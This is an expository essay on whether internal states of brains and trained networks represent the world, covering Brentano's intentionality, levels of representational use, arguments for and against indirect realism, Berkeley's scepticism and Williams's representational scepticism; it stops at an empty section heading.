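# Whether internal states represent the world, in minds and in trained networks

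## What does it mean to say that an internal state represents something?

A representation stands for something else and can be right or wrong about it, as a map or a sentence can. Most cognitive scientists believe that brains contain representations, so that a pattern of firing in a rat's brain might stand for a corner of a maze. Engineers talk the same way about artificial neural networks, which are programs that get their behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The modern argument about what would make such claims true dates from the 1870s.

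*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, uses *internal state* for any measurable condition inside a system, whether or not it turns out to represent anything. Firing rates in a patch of cortex are internal states, and so are the activations of a trained network. Such a network passes its input, for example an image encoded as numbers, through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and these are its activations for that input.

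The usual reason for supposing that internal states represent things is to explain how we can plan around objects outside us. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, gives the example of seeing a cab approach and then hailing it or getting out of its way. The cab is in the street and the planning happens inside you, so something has to connect the two. The popular answer is that you are in a state that stands for the approaching cab, and that this state guides the plan. Martínez points out that this leaves most of the mystery unsolved, because we still don't know how a state inside your body can be about a cab.

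### Brentano's problem

In 1874, the philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano made this aboutness central to the study of mind. He held that all mental phenomena are directed at something and that no physical phenomenon is. For example, a person who loves must love something, and a person who judges must affirm or deny something. Philosophers call this directedness *intentionality*, a technical term that has little to do with intending to act.

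Aboutness is puzzling because it fits the pattern of ordinary relations so badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example that if Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both of them must exist, but a person can admire Sherlock Holmes, who never existed. In a 1911 appendix, Brentano compared thinking with relations in the physical world. If one thing is larger than another, or causes it, both are real, but with thinking, only the thinker has to exist. Denial is the most awkward case, because someone who correctly judges that there are no unicorns seems to stand in some relation to unicorns, yet the judgement is correct only because there aren't any. Brentano concluded that aboutness is "quasi-relational", meaning that it only resembles a relation.

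That labels the difficulty but doesn't resolve it. The natural way to explain aboutness in physical terms, that a brain state is about whatever causes it, has trouble explaining thoughts about unicorns. Causation is one of the relations Brentano listed as requiring both related things to exist, and unicorns don't exist, so they can't cause brain states.

The problem remains even when the object exists. Suppose Ava has a belief about a politician she has never met. The belief is a state of Ava, but it also seems essential to the belief that it is about someone else, far away. How can it be both? Unlike physical relations, beliefs can also depend on which name is used for their object. If you kick a man, you kick him whatever name he goes by. But someone can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is, because they never learned that these are two names for the same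 planet.

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, Brentano's student Twardowski distinguished the object of a mental act from its content. He held that every mental act has an object, but that some of these objects don't exist. Brentano came to reject non-existent objects, as have most analytic philosophers. But Martínez lists the requirement behind Twardowski's proposal, that it must be possible for a state to represent what isn't there, among the widely agreed constraints on any theory of representation.

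### A map with the road in the wrong place

A paper map of a river valley might show a road along the east bank when the real road runs along the west bank.

The map's paper and ink are the *vehicle*, the physical thing that does the representing. The *content* is what the map represents as being so, namely that a road runs along the east bank. Vehicle and content have different properties, and it's easy to mistake the properties of one for those of the other. The line on the paper is red and a millimetre wide, but the road doesn't have to be. The philosopher Hurley warns against the same mistake in thinking about minds, where the vehicles are events in the brain. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* shows how the warning applies to experience. On one prominent view, an experience of a clear sky is not itself blue, just as the thought that snow is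 cold is not itself cold.

A map that shows a road in the wrong place *misrepresents* the valley. This is an error only because the map is supposed to show where the road goes; a chemist examining the ink would find nothing wrong with it. The map is still a map of this valley, which is why we call it wrong instead of calling it a correct map of somewhere else. A mapmaker could also draw a bridge that nobody ever built. The map would then have content that corresponds to nothing in the world, which is the problem Brentano raised about thought.

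The map is a poor guide to minds in one respect. It has content because people make and read maps, so many philosophers call its content *derived*. Nobody inside the head reads the brain's states, so if those states have content, they must have it without such a reader. *Mental Content* (Schulte 2023) lists causal, informational, teleological and structuralist theories of how they could, and these disagree about nearly everything else.

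### Carrying information is not enough

Smoke carries information about fire because it varies reliably with fire. In the same way, the rings in a stump carry information about how long the tree lived. But a brain state may need to do more than carry information about something in order to represent it.

The difficulty in defining representation is explaining how a representation can be wrong. The philosopher Paul Grice contrasted smoke, which "naturally" means fire, with the word "fire", which a liar can use when nothing is burning. If smoke sometimes comes from a smoke machine instead of a fire, then it is weaker evidence of fire than we thought, but it doesn't misrepresent anything.

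Martínez observes that nothing in a tree reads its rings, so they represent nothing to anything in the tree. After severe droughts and fires a tree may have fewer rings than years, and it may seem natural to say that the stump then misrepresents its age, but the rule of one ring per year belongs to the people who count. Many theorists conclude that a representation needs a *consumer*, a mechanism that takes up the state and uses it. Researchers in different sciences disagree about how much use is enough.

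### Three levels of use

Baker and colleagues sort what researchers mean by "representation" into three levels, according to how much each meaning implies about how the internal state is used. They do not pick one as the definition.

At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information. On this definition, your heart rate represents your excitement, and the activations in a network's hidden layers represent its input. Machine learning researchers commonly use the term this way. It lets them test for a statistical dependence directly and compare the mathematical properties of different representations without first settling what a representation "really" is.

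The drawback is that almost everything qualifies, since effects represent their causes and causes represent their effects. A single state also represents many things at once. A cell in the primary visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a bit of texture. Nor is there room for mistakes, as Baker and colleagues show with prism glasses. Someone wearing glasses that flip the image entering the eyes reaches to the left for an object that is on the right. We want to say that the wearer's visual system has misrepresented where the object is. Yet the wearer's internal states depend on the scene just as tightly as anyone else's, so nothing at Level 1 distinguishes the person who errs from the person who doesn't.

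Level 2 adds that the state must be fit for use. This can mean that the information bears on the system's goals. The texture of a maze's walls, for example, is useless to a rat looking for the way through, unless the rat could climb out. It can also mean that the information is in a format that some later stage could read. Signals leaving the retina contain information about which object is in view, but it is too tangled for a simple readout to recover. Researchers commonly test for a usable format with a *linear decoder*, a procedure that adds up the measured activity with fixed weights and bases its output on the total.

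Processing a signal can never add information about its source, so at Level 1 the later stages of vision can at best match the earlier ones. At Level 2 the later stages do better, because they make the identity of objects easy to read off. Level 2 also allows for error. Suppose the fusiform face area (a region of the brain that responds to faces) responded in exactly the same way to certain electrical outlets. At Level 1 it would correctly represent "face or outlet", but if we take its task to be spotting people, its response to an outlet would be a mistake.

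But the researcher supplies the task and decides which decoders count. Two researchers who choose differently will attribute different contents, and Level 2 provides no way to settle who is right. The state may also do nothing, since a researcher can decode information from one part of the brain even when no other part uses it.

Level 3 therefore requires that the system actually use the information a state carries. When a subject judges which way a field of moving dots is drifting overall, many of its internal states carry information about the motion of individual dots, but only some of them affect the verdict. Researchers find out which ones do by intervening on them. Intervening on the cortical area MT changes a monkey's decisions in tasks of this kind, which is a large part of the case that MT represents the direction of motion. Baker and colleagues apply the same standard to large language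 models. For them, activations that correlate with a concept are Level 2 evidence, and reaching Level 3 requires changing the activations and seeing the output change as predicted.

When someone wearing prism glasses reaches for an object and misses, the object's location is present in their visual system and could in principle be used. The fault is in the link between that information and the reaching arm, which Baker and colleagues call *misuse*.

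A driver can end up in the wrong place because the map is wrong or because they are holding a correct map upside down. Both drivers may make the same wrong turn, so which one the wearer resembles depends on what the visual state's content was to begin with.

Even Level 3 doesn't settle exactly what a state represents. We have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the frog to snap at them, but researchers still dispute whether the content is closer to "frog food" or to "small moving thing". Interventions on brains are also crude, often affecting whole regions at once. Strictly requiring that a state be used now would also exclude states that matter only later. For example, somebody who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound can do almost nothing with it until they learn the language.

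Baker and colleagues insist that the levels are neither ranked nor nested, since each suits different research. Moving from one level to another without justification is still a practical hazard. At a conference in 2024, they asked visitors to their poster at which level they thought about representation and at which level they published. Some thought at a higher level than they published, and nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it fits a familiar pattern in which a paper shows that a decoder can extract information from a layer and readers conclude that the system uses that information.

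### Three claims under one name

The word "representationalism" runs together three claims that a person can hold separately:

- (a) Internal states have content.
- (b) Their content explains behaviour.
- (c) What we are aware of is the representation and not the thing.

Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, uses the word for the view that human cognitive capacities are representational capacities, which takes in (a) and leans towards (b). *Descartes, Representation and the Intelligibility of Sense-Perception* uses it for indirect realism, the view that there is an outside world but that we perceive it only by way of something else, and that is the territory of (c). (Philosophers of consciousness have yet another use for the word, which doesn't matter here.)

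Egan holds, roughly, that we can attribute content to internal states while denying that the content explains anything (*Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her own book). For her, a theory of vision explains our success by describing a causal mechanism, the mathematical function it computes, and the normal surroundings in which computing that function is useful. Calling one of the states "a representation of an edge" is a *gloss* on that explanation. The gloss helps scientists sort the mechanism's runs into accurate ones and mistakes, but the same state might have had another content or none. So Egan accepts (a) only in a weak form and rejects (b). *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) replies that in some parts of neuroscience content is part of the explanation.

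Claim (c) is instead about awareness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objects of Perception* illustrates it with a yellow coffee cup. According to the indirect realist, the cup causes a flat yellow item in the mind, called a *sense datum*. You perceive the sense datum directly, and you perceive the cup only in virtue of being aware of the sense datum.

Neither (a) nor (b) requires you to be aware of the state that represents something. A state of your visual system may represent the cup, and its content may explain why your hand goes to the right place, without your being aware of the state. The comparison with a paper map is misleading here again, because a driver looks at the map and works out from it where the road must be. If we apply that feature to the mind, we assume an inner onlooker, which (a) and (b) don't mention.

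Some philosophers even use content to argue in the opposite direction. They appeal to the transparency of experience, the idea that when you try to attend to your experience of the cup, you seem to see through it to the cup and its colour. On their view, the yellow you notice is a property that the experience represents the cup as having, so you needn't be looking at a yellow item in the mind.

Some philosophers combine inner representations with direct realism, the view that in ordinary perception we are aware of outside things themselves. *A new objection to representationalist direct realism* (2020) argues that these representations match their targets only in how they relate to one another, and that this is too little to give the direct contact that direct realism promises. Whether or not this objection succeeds, it relies on premises of its own, as does the argument from illusion, the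 best-known argument for (c). Without some such argument, (c) does not follow from (a) or (b).

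## Why conclude that we perceive inner representations rather than things?

Three arguments have led philosophers to (c), the claim that we are aware of representations and not of things. One starts from illusions, one from hallucinations, and one from the physical process by which we see. All three are about what we perceive *directly*, rather than by way of something else, such as a sense datum.

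### A straight stick that looks bent

If you put a straight stick into water at an angle, it looks bent where it meets the surface. The argument from illusion runs:

1. The stick looks bent to you, but it is straight.
2. If something looks bent to you, you are directly aware of something that is bent.
3. The stick isn't bent, so what you are directly aware of isn't the stick.
4. The same account must apply when you see a stick as it really is.
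5. So you are never directly aware of sticks or other outside things.

The argument depends mainly on premise 2. Howard Robinson calls its general form the *Phenomenal Principle*, which says that whenever something appears to you to have a quality such as a shape or a colour, you are aware of something that really has it. C. D. Broad defended the principle in 1923 with the example of a penny that looks elliptical from an angle. If nothing elliptical is before your mind, he asked, why does the penny look elliptical rather than some other shape? H. H. Price thought the principle too obvious to need an argument.

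John Locke is the traditional source of indirect realism. In 1690 he called the immediate objects of perception "ideas". On the usual reading, which some scholars dispute, the bent thing in our example would be an idea. The sense-datum theorists of the twentieth century, including Broad and Price, made the Phenomenal Principle explicit and called the bent thing a sense datum. The principle doesn't establish that the bent thing is in the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005), G. E. Moore at first took sense data to be non-physical objects that exist independently of us, and later theorists commonly took them to depend on the mind.

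The support for premise 4 is that accurate perceptions can change gradually into illusions. If you slowly turn up a yellow lamp on a white wall, the wall looks a little yellower at each moment, but you never seem to stop seeing the wall and start seeing something else.

There is also a gap before step 3. French and Walters have argued that premises 1 and 2 imply only that you are aware of something bent that isn't the stick. You might be directly aware of the stick as well. The indirect realist has to add that awareness of the bent thing excludes direct awareness of the stick, and it isn't obvious why it should.

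### An oak that isn't there

French and Phillips (2023), in *Naïve Realism, the Slightest Philosophy, and the Slightest Science*, ask us to imagine seeing an ancient oak in a park, and then having an experience just like it with no oak present. Real hallucinations are seldom this convincing, but the argument only needs a perfect one to be possible:

1. You could hallucinate an oak and be unable to tell, from the inside, that you weren't seeing one.
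2. In that hallucination you would not be directly aware of an oak or any other outside thing.
3. Seeing an oak and hallucinating one are fundamentally the same kind of experience.
4. So even when you see an oak, your experience doesn't consist in direct awareness of it.

Premise 2 follows from what we mean by a hallucination, so the argument rests mainly on premise 3, the *common kind claim*. But the conclusion is only about what your experience doesn't consist in, and you could accept it while thinking that the hallucinator is aware of nothing at all. To conclude that you see an inner oak-like item, you need the Phenomenal Principle again. Something looks green and leafy to the hallucinator, so by that principle there must be something green and leafy that they are aware of.

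### A star that may have burnt out

The last argument starts from how light reaches us:

1. Light from a distant star takes years to arrive, and the star may have stopped existing in the meantime.
2. You can be directly aware only of what exists while you are aware of it.
3. So when the star no longer exists, you aren't directly aware of it, although the sky looks just as it would if the star were still there.
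4. Light and nerve signals always take some time, so the same account applies to everything you see.
5. So you are never directly aware of outside things.

Another version of the argument doesn't depend on the time a star's light takes to reach you. It starts from the fact that the star affects your experience only through a chain of events that ends in your brain. If we could produce the last event in some other way, you would have the same experience, so on this argument what you directly perceive must be at the brain's end of the chain.

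The philosopher John Searle thinks this confuses having an experience with perceiving one. In a passage quoted in *A new objection to representationalist direct realism*, he grants that brain processes cause a visual experience but denies that you see the experience, because having it is the seeing. The causal chain explains how you come to see the star, but it doesn't follow that you see the experience at the end of it.

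The delay needs a separate answer, and the simplest is to deny premise 2 and say that you see the star as it was. This is awkward for philosophers who think the object is part of the experience, because they have to accept that a vanished star is part of something happening now. But indirect realists also have to show that you must be directly aware of something. Otherwise, even if you aren't directly aware of the star, it doesn't follow that you are aware of an inner item instead.

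### Reid and Austin on how things look

David Hume gave a one-sentence version of the argument from illusion in 1748. The table we see seems to shrink as we back away, but the real table stays the same size, so we must be seeing only an image.

Thomas Reid answered Hume in 1785 by distinguishing the table's real size, which we measure in feet and inches, from its apparent size, which depends on the angle it takes up at the eye. A table of constant size has to take up a smaller angle as you back away, so we should expect to notice what Hume noticed if we are seeing the real table. Reid therefore denied Hume's version of premise 1, which says that the table looks some way that it isn't. French and Phillips add that the table may go on looking the same size even as its apparent size, in Reid's sense, changes.

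J. L. Austin attacked the Phenomenal Principle itself in *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962). Suppose somebody disguises a church as a barn. We then see a church that looks like a barn, and nobody thinks we really see a second, barn-shaped object. In the same way, Austin thought, a straight stick in water can look bent without anything being bent.

Defenders of the principle can reply that they meant it as a claim about what experience is like, not as a rule about the word "looks", and Broad's question still needs an answer. Bill Brewer answers it in terms of the outside object. A piece of white chalk may look red under unusual lighting because, in that light, it is similar to a typical piece of red chalk in ways that matter to our visual system. This explains why the chalk looks red rather than green, using only the chalk, the light and the viewer's visual system.

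I think this mostly answers the arguments from the stick and the penny, but not the one from the hallucinated oak, because there is no object there to resemble an oak in any light.

### Content without an inner object

Intentionalists explain both illusion and hallucination by saying that experience has content. When a white wall looks yellow to you, your experience misrepresents the wall as yellow, and nothing has to be yellow. So intentionalists deny the Phenomenal Principle, and unlike Austin they have a general account to replace it.

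One worry is that the account leaves out how experience feels. You can believe or hope that a wall is yellow without anything looking yellow to you, so representing yellow can't be enough for an experience of it. Some early intentionalists said that perceiving is acquiring a belief. The Müller-Lyer illusion is evidence against this, because two equal lines still look unequal after you have measured them and believe they are equal. Later intentionalists usually treat experience as its own kind of representation. Some take it as a basic fact that this kind has a feel, and others add *qualia*, qualities of the experience that don't represent anything, but neither approach does much to explain the feel.

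Intentionalists make a more important concession in accepting the common kind claim. They therefore also have to accept the negative conclusion of the argument from hallucination, that an experience of an oak never consists in having the oak itself present to you, because you could have the same experience with no oak there.

Intentionalists can still call perception of an oak direct, because your experience represents the oak, the oak causes the experience in the right way, and you don't perceive the oak by perceiving anything else. But it is hard to say what counts as the right way. For example, a scientist who sees an oak in front of you might stimulate your brain to give you a matching hallucination. The oak then helps to cause an accurate experience of an oak, but you don't see it. French and Phillips count such cases against intentionalism. They also object that, on this account, the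 oak only causes the experience, whereas it had seemed to be part of it.

### Seeing and hallucinating as different kinds of state

Disjunctivists deny the common kind claim. They hold that when it seems to you that there's an oak, either you are seeing an oak or you are in some other state that you can't tell apart from seeing one. John McDowell, who developed the position along with M. G. F. Martin and others, describes perception as "openness to the world," meaning that when all goes well, you are directly aware of the fact that an oak is there, with no inner appearance standing in for it.

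Austin pointed out that a bar of soap can look exactly like a lemon without being the same kind of thing. Similarly, if two states seem the same from the inside, it doesn't follow that they have the same nature.

Most disjunctivists adopt the view to protect *naive realism*, a stronger claim than the direct realism that intentionalists defend. Naive realists hold that the oak is literally part of the experience of seeing it. French and Phillips compare this to a car crashing into a wall, which couldn't happen without the wall.

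According to the main objection, if a scientist reproduced the brain state you were in when you saw the oak, the resulting hallucination would be the same kind of event as the seeing, because it would have the same immediate cause. Martin replies that the same cause isn't enough when an event also needs other parts. If the oak is part of seeing the oak, then the same brain state without an oak produces a different kind of event.

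But the argument also works in the opposite direction. Whatever the hallucination consists in, the brain state is enough to produce it, and you are in that brain state when you see the oak too. So the same kind of event must also occur when you see the oak. In the hallucination, that event is enough to explain why it seems to you that an oak is there. It seems able to explain the same thing when you see the oak, without the real oak being part of the explanation.

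Martin answers by saying as little as possible about hallucination. For him, a perfect hallucination of an oak is just a state that you can't tell apart from seeing an oak by introspection. Seeing an oak also fits this description, but trivially, because nothing can be told apart from itself. We can then explain why the hallucination seems as it does only by mentioning seeing an oak, so this explanation can't make the seeing redundant. The view is consistent, but many critics find it unsatisfying. We'd expect something about the hallucinator's state to make it impossible to tell apart from seeing an oak, and Martin declines to say what.

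### Smells that the chemistry doesn't predict

In *Experiences Are Representations*, Pautz sets illusions and hallucinations aside and argues that naive realism fails even for normal perception, because the character of experience follows the brain's internal processing more closely than it follows the things perceived.

One of Pautz's cases compares the chemicals citral, R-limonene and R-carvone. R-limonene is chemically more like R-carvone than it is like citral, but it smells of citrus, as citral does, while R-carvone smells minty. So the chemistry doesn't predict which smells people find alike. Brain activity predicts this better. Pautz relies on a 2009 experiment in which Howard and colleagues used brain imaging to record activity in the posterior piriform cortex, a region that processes smells. They found that the more alike two patterns of activity were, the more alike people rated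 the smells.

Pautz then imagines a twin from a human-like species whose brain is wired differently further along from the nose. The twin's nose and brain respond to the same properties of the same three chemicals as yours do. But in the twin's cortex, the pattern for R-limonene resembles the pattern for R-carvone, so the twin sorts R-limonene with the mints. Given what we know about humans, Pautz says, the only reasonable answer is that R-limonene smells minty to the twin. Yet a naive realist who explains the character of an experience by the outside properties you are in contact with has to say that it smells the same to both of you, because you are both in contact with the same properties.

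Pautz reports Brewer's reply that the naive realist could hold that smells are real properties of the chemicals, and that citral and R-limonene were similar in smell long before anybody smelled them. We would then expect our brains to have evolved similar states for detecting them. Pautz answers that there is no reason evolution would have done this. How similar two brain states are depends on chemical structure, the receptors that respond to it, later wiring, and what a particular species needed to do. The similarity between the supposed smells themselves makes no difference to any of these, so it would be a coincidence if the similarity between the brain states matched it.

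The experiment is evidence only that activity in one brain region goes with similarity ratings in actual people, and the verdict about the twin extrapolates from that. But actual people with normal sight may differ from one another in a similar way. French and Phillips discuss Berit Brogaard's argument that some men with normal colour vision have different experiences of exactly the same thing because of small genetic differences in their sensitivity to red light.

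French and Phillips reply to this kind of argument by rejecting the assumption that the character of an experience comes entirely from the things perceived. They think it also depends on how you perceive them. A red car looks red in daylight and orange under a street lamp, though the car and its colour are the same and you see the car both times. Differences in the brain could likewise change how you perceive a thing while you still perceive the thing itself. They borrow John Campbell's comparison of visual processing to a pane of unstable material that needs constant adjustment to stay transparent. The adjustments may be very complicated, and may even involve representations in the brain, but you still see the street outside through the pane.

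This answers the charge that naive realists ignore the brain, but I don't think it fully answers Pautz. In another version of his story, a ball looks bluish to you and greenish to your twin, and he asks what these two colours are. They can't both be the ball's own colour, since you and your twin respond to the same property of the ball. If they are features of your two brains, then each of you mistakes something in your head for the surface of a ball. The remaining option is that the ball has both colours, each relative to a kind of perceiver. French suggested this to Pautz, who thinks it fails for reasons he gives elsewhere.

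Pautz's own theory also has a drawback, because he concludes that the qualities we experience are "projected", meaning the ball outside doesn't have the bluish colour it appears to have. But he doesn't return to sense data, because he holds that an experience can represent a bluish ball when nothing, inside or outside the head, is bluish. So his argument threatens naive realism but doesn't support (c).

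### Do representations rule out direct awareness?

*A new objection to representationalist direct realism* disputes this combination of inner representations with direct awareness of things. It grants that we don't perceive the representations, and even that what an experience is like is the same thing as its content. But it argues that perception is direct only if the representation presents objects as having properties they really have, and that a representation can guide behaviour without doing this, as long as it corresponds to them in some useful way.

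The paper's example is a small neural network that learned to recognise faces in photographs. In a simplified version, each face activates three cells, and their activity levels vary with the fullness of the mouth, the width of the nose and the distance between the eyes. If we treat the three levels as coordinates, each face is a point in a three-dimensional space, and similar faces lie close together. An animal with such a network could treat a stranger as a friend if the stranger's point lay nearer to a friend's than to an enemy's.

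Nothing inside the network labels the first cell "mouth". A set of geometrical shapes that differed in number of sides, shading and size could have exactly the same pattern of similarities as the faces, and so could fit the same arrangement of points. The paper concludes that the points contain information only about how faces compare with one another, whereas direct awareness would require information about what a face is like.

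The obvious objection is that the argument looks for content only inside the system. The first cell's activity depends on mouths, not on how many sides a shape has. Many philosophers think such connections to outside things help determine what a state represents. If they're right, the cell can represent a mouth as full without a label and without resembling a mouth. The paper describes such theories as too abstract to help, but a lack of detail wouldn't show that content can't depend on outside connections.

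But Pautz's twins make this reply harder to use. They have the same connections to the same chemicals but, if he is right, they smell different qualities. So an intentionalist who agrees with him can't also say that connections to the chemicals determine which smell each twin experiences. The objection therefore keeps some force, at least for smells and colours.

### What philosophers believe

Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world. Respondents could choose more than one answer to a question. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give the following shares, where "representationalism" is the view I have been calling intentionalism.

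| Question and answer | Accept or lean towards | Chose only this answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceptual experience** (1,323 answers) | | |
| Representationalism | 39.3% | 36.1% |
| Disjunctivism | 15.7% | 13.8% |
| Qualia theory | 15.1% | 13.3% |
| Sense-datum theory | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| Other | 32.9% | – |
| **External world** (1,764 answers) | | |
| Non-sceptical realism | 79.5% | 78.2% |
| Idealism | 6.6% | 5.4% |
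| Scepticism | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| Other | 11.6% | – |

The sense-datum theory, once the standard way of developing indirect realism, now has very few supporters. The 39% for representationalism should not be read as support for (c), since most representationalists reject sense data and many consider themselves direct realists. The "other" answers, and the 462 people who skipped the question on perception or didn't know enough to answer it, suggest that this question is much less settled than the one about the external world. The large majority for non-sceptical realism does not count against indirect realism, because indirect realists such as Locke also believed in an external world that we can know about.

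## If we perceive only representations, can we know or even think about an outside world?

If indirect realism is true, you can't check an experience against the thing it represents the way you can check a portrait against the person it shows, because looking at the thing again only gives you another experience. So it is hard to see how you could find out whether your experiences match outside things, or whether outside things exist at all.

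Philosophers call this supposed barrier between us and the outside world the *veil of perception*. Caston, in *The Veil of Perception*, finds versions of the idea in Plotinus and Sextus Empiricus, who used it to criticise still earlier philosophers, although it is usually thought to be an early modern invention.

### Berkeley's sceptical argument

The best-known version of the argument dates from 1710. George Berkeley, in *Selections from A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge*, argues roughly as follows, using "ideas", as Locke did, for whatever we immediately perceive:

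1. If we know that there are outside bodies, we know it either by our senses or by reasoning.
2. By our senses we know only our own ideas.
3. So we would have to infer the bodies from the ideas.
4. But our ideas don't guarantee that there are bodies. Dreams show that we can have ideas of things that aren't there, and we might have had all our present ideas without any bodies.
5. So we don't know that there are outside bodies.

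Indirect realists themselves believe premise 2. To support premise 4, Berkeley asks you to imagine a world without bodies, containing a mind that has the same ideas as you, in the same order and just as vivid. That mind would have as much reason as you do to believe in bodies, but it would be wrong.

The weak point is the step from 4 to 5, since we often know things by reasoning that doesn't guarantee its conclusion. A doctor, for example, can infer an infection from a fever and a rash. Berkeley considers the suggestion that bodies are at least the easiest explanation of our ideas, and answers that his opponents admit they can't understand how a body could act on a mind. His answer seems too demanding, because people knew that aspirin relieves pain long before they knew how. But doctors have observed infections and fevers together, whereas nobody has observed an idea alongside the body that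 supposedly causes it.

### "An idea can be like nothing but an idea"

Berkeley wanted to remove doubt about tables and apples. He thought the doubt came from believing that they are something other than ideas.

Locke and others had said that some of our ideas, such as those of shape and motion, resemble qualities in outside bodies. Berkeley replied that an idea can only be like another idea, a claim now called his *likeness principle*. He argued that if we can perceive the outside originals that our ideas supposedly copy, those originals are ideas too. If we can't perceive them, a colour would have to be like something invisible, and hardness like something nobody could touch, which he thought made no sense.

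Commentators disagree about why Berkeley believed the principle. Bartha (2022), in *Resemblance, Representation and Scepticism*, describes several proposals. According to Cummins, Berkeley thought that things can resemble each other only if they share a property of the same basic kind, and that mental ideas share none with things that nobody can perceive. According to Winkler, Berkeley's reason was that we can never compare an idea with an outside quality. Neither reason is conclusive. Five thoughts and five stones are alike in number, although thoughts and stones are very different kinds of thing.

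Many commentators think that Berkeley also meant to show that ideas can't *represent* outside bodies. This conclusion needs the further premise that representing something requires resembling it. West, in *Why Can An Idea Be Like Nothing But Another Idea?* (2021), takes him to believe that ideas represent by resemblance. Bartha replies that Berkeley doesn't state the premise in these passages and doesn't need it, because he is only trying to show that matter can't have qualities like the ones we perceive. Locke probably wouldn't have accepted the premise. He thought that our ideas of colours don't resemble their causes, but he didn't conclude that they fail to represent them.

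Berkeley's own view is that an apple is a collection of ideas: a colour, taste, smell, shape and texture that we have found to go together. For an apple to exist is for some mind to perceive it, so there is nothing behind our ideas for us to be wrong about. The apple can still exist in the mind of God when no human is looking.

Hofweber (2017), in *Conceptual Idealism Without Ontological Idealism*, objects to forms of idealism that make things depend on human minds, because there were dinosaurs before there were humans. Replying that dinosaurs would have been perceived if humans had been around doesn't help, since this describes what would have existed in those circumstances, not what did exist. Berkeley can answer that God perceived the dinosaurs, but this answer requires that God exists.

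*Phenomenalists* tried to do without a world outside experience. They held that a table in the library is nothing more than the sense data that people have had, will have, or would have if they went to the library. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* reports Roderick Chisholm's objection that the table could be there even if you went to the library and had no experience of it, because you were struck blind at the door. To exclude such cases, a phenomenalist has to mention healthy eyes and working lights, but these are material objects too, so they must also be defined in terms of sense data.

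### Kant on things as they appear

Immanuel Kant held in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that we know things only as they appear to us, not as they are in themselves. He thought space and time belong to our way of perceiving things, and that this explains how we can know, before meeting an object, that it will obey the laws of geometry.

Kant thought that his view would protect us from scepticism. He held that things in space, such as tables and stars, are appearances, so we can perceive them without inferring them from anything. He thought scepticism was a problem for philosophers who suppose that tables exist in space independently of our way of perceiving, because they then have to infer the tables from ideas. In the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787), he also argued that we couldn't be aware of our own experiences as ordered in time unless we perceived something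 lasting in space.

Scholars still dispute what Kant meant by an appearance. On one reading, appearances are mental, and things in themselves are a separate set of things that we can never know. Kant then looks rather like an indirect realist who has given up on learning what the outside world is like. On another reading, there is only one set of things, which we can consider either as they appear to perceivers like us or apart from any perceiver. In that case, you see the table itself, and you are ignorant only of what it is like apart from the way you perceive it.

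### Thinking about stars from inside a bubble

Scepticism about knowledge assumes that we understand the claim that there is an outside world. *Representational Scepticism* (Williams, 2016) examines a stronger doubt about whether we can even think about such a world. Suppose you judge that there is sealing wax on an envelope. A *representational sceptic* might say that your judgement is true as long as you are having experiences of the sealing-wax kind. The sceptic would add that there may be real wax outside your mind, but none of your thoughts is about it.

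The argument for this starts from *interpretationism*, a theory of what makes it true that someone has certain beliefs and desires. On the version Williams discusses, you have whichever beliefs and desires make your choices rational given your evidence, including the choices you would make in other situations.

Suppose Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end, and the notes fly up so that he can catch them. The obvious interpretation is that Karl wants to be rich in a normal world and believes he is in one. He might instead believe that the world behaves normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and want to be rich in a world like that. This odd interpretation explains his action equally well.

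The philosopher David Lewis sketched this puzzle in 1984, and Williams works out why it doesn't depend on the seesaw. We can sort possible worlds into *cells*, putting two worlds in the same cell if nothing Karl could perceive and nothing he could do would distinguish them. A normal world and a world with the same bubble and nothing outside it belong in the same cell. According to evidential decision theory, which ranks an action by how good the news would be that you had done it, the value of an action A is

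v(A) = Σ p(c | A) · v(c),

where the sum runs over the cells c in which Karl does A, p(c | A) is the probability he gives to a cell if he does A, and v(c) is how good he thinks that cell is on average. The formula mentions only whole cells. So we can move all of a cell's probability from its normal worlds to its bubble worlds, and as long as the cell keeps the same probability and value, every action keeps the same value too. New evidence doesn't help, because it only ever rules out whole cells.

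If interpretationism fully explains what thoughts are about, there is no fact about whether Karl thinks about distant stars or only about a bubble in which everything looks as if there were stars.

Lewis himself preferred causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by how well it would turn out against each possible background, weighted by how likely that background is whatever you do. His sketch fails on that theory. Williams imagines a politician who is 98% sure that the world is normal, and values announcing a new tax there at 10. She gives the remaining 2% to a bubble surrounded by hellfire, where she values the announcement at −100. The expected value of announcing the tax is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−100) = 7.8. Lewis's method swaps the normal and bubble worlds in which she makes the announcement, but leaves the other worlds alone. That makes the two backgrounds equally likely, and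 the value becomes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45. But Williams shows that the puzzle returns if we swap the two backgrounds completely, giving the bubble all the probabilities and values that belonged to the normal world, and vice versa.

An idealist can avoid the problem by denying that there are two possibilities. If worlds can differ only in what people experience and will, then the worlds in a cell are one world, and Karl's thoughts aren't missing anything. A realist has to find something besides rational choice that makes Karl's thoughts refer to the wider world. Lewis proposed that some contents are more *eligible* than others, roughly because they involve properties closer to those of fundamental physics. Williams is sympathetic, but points out that this proposal is hard to apply to thoughts unless they are structured like sentences.

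The puzzle of how we can know or think about anything beyond what we perceive arises even without indirect realism, although indirect realism makes it worse. If your evidence consists of sense data, even houses and stars lie beyond it. If you perceive houses and stars directly, the puzzle remains for everything you don't perceive.

### Why experience is orderly and full of gaps

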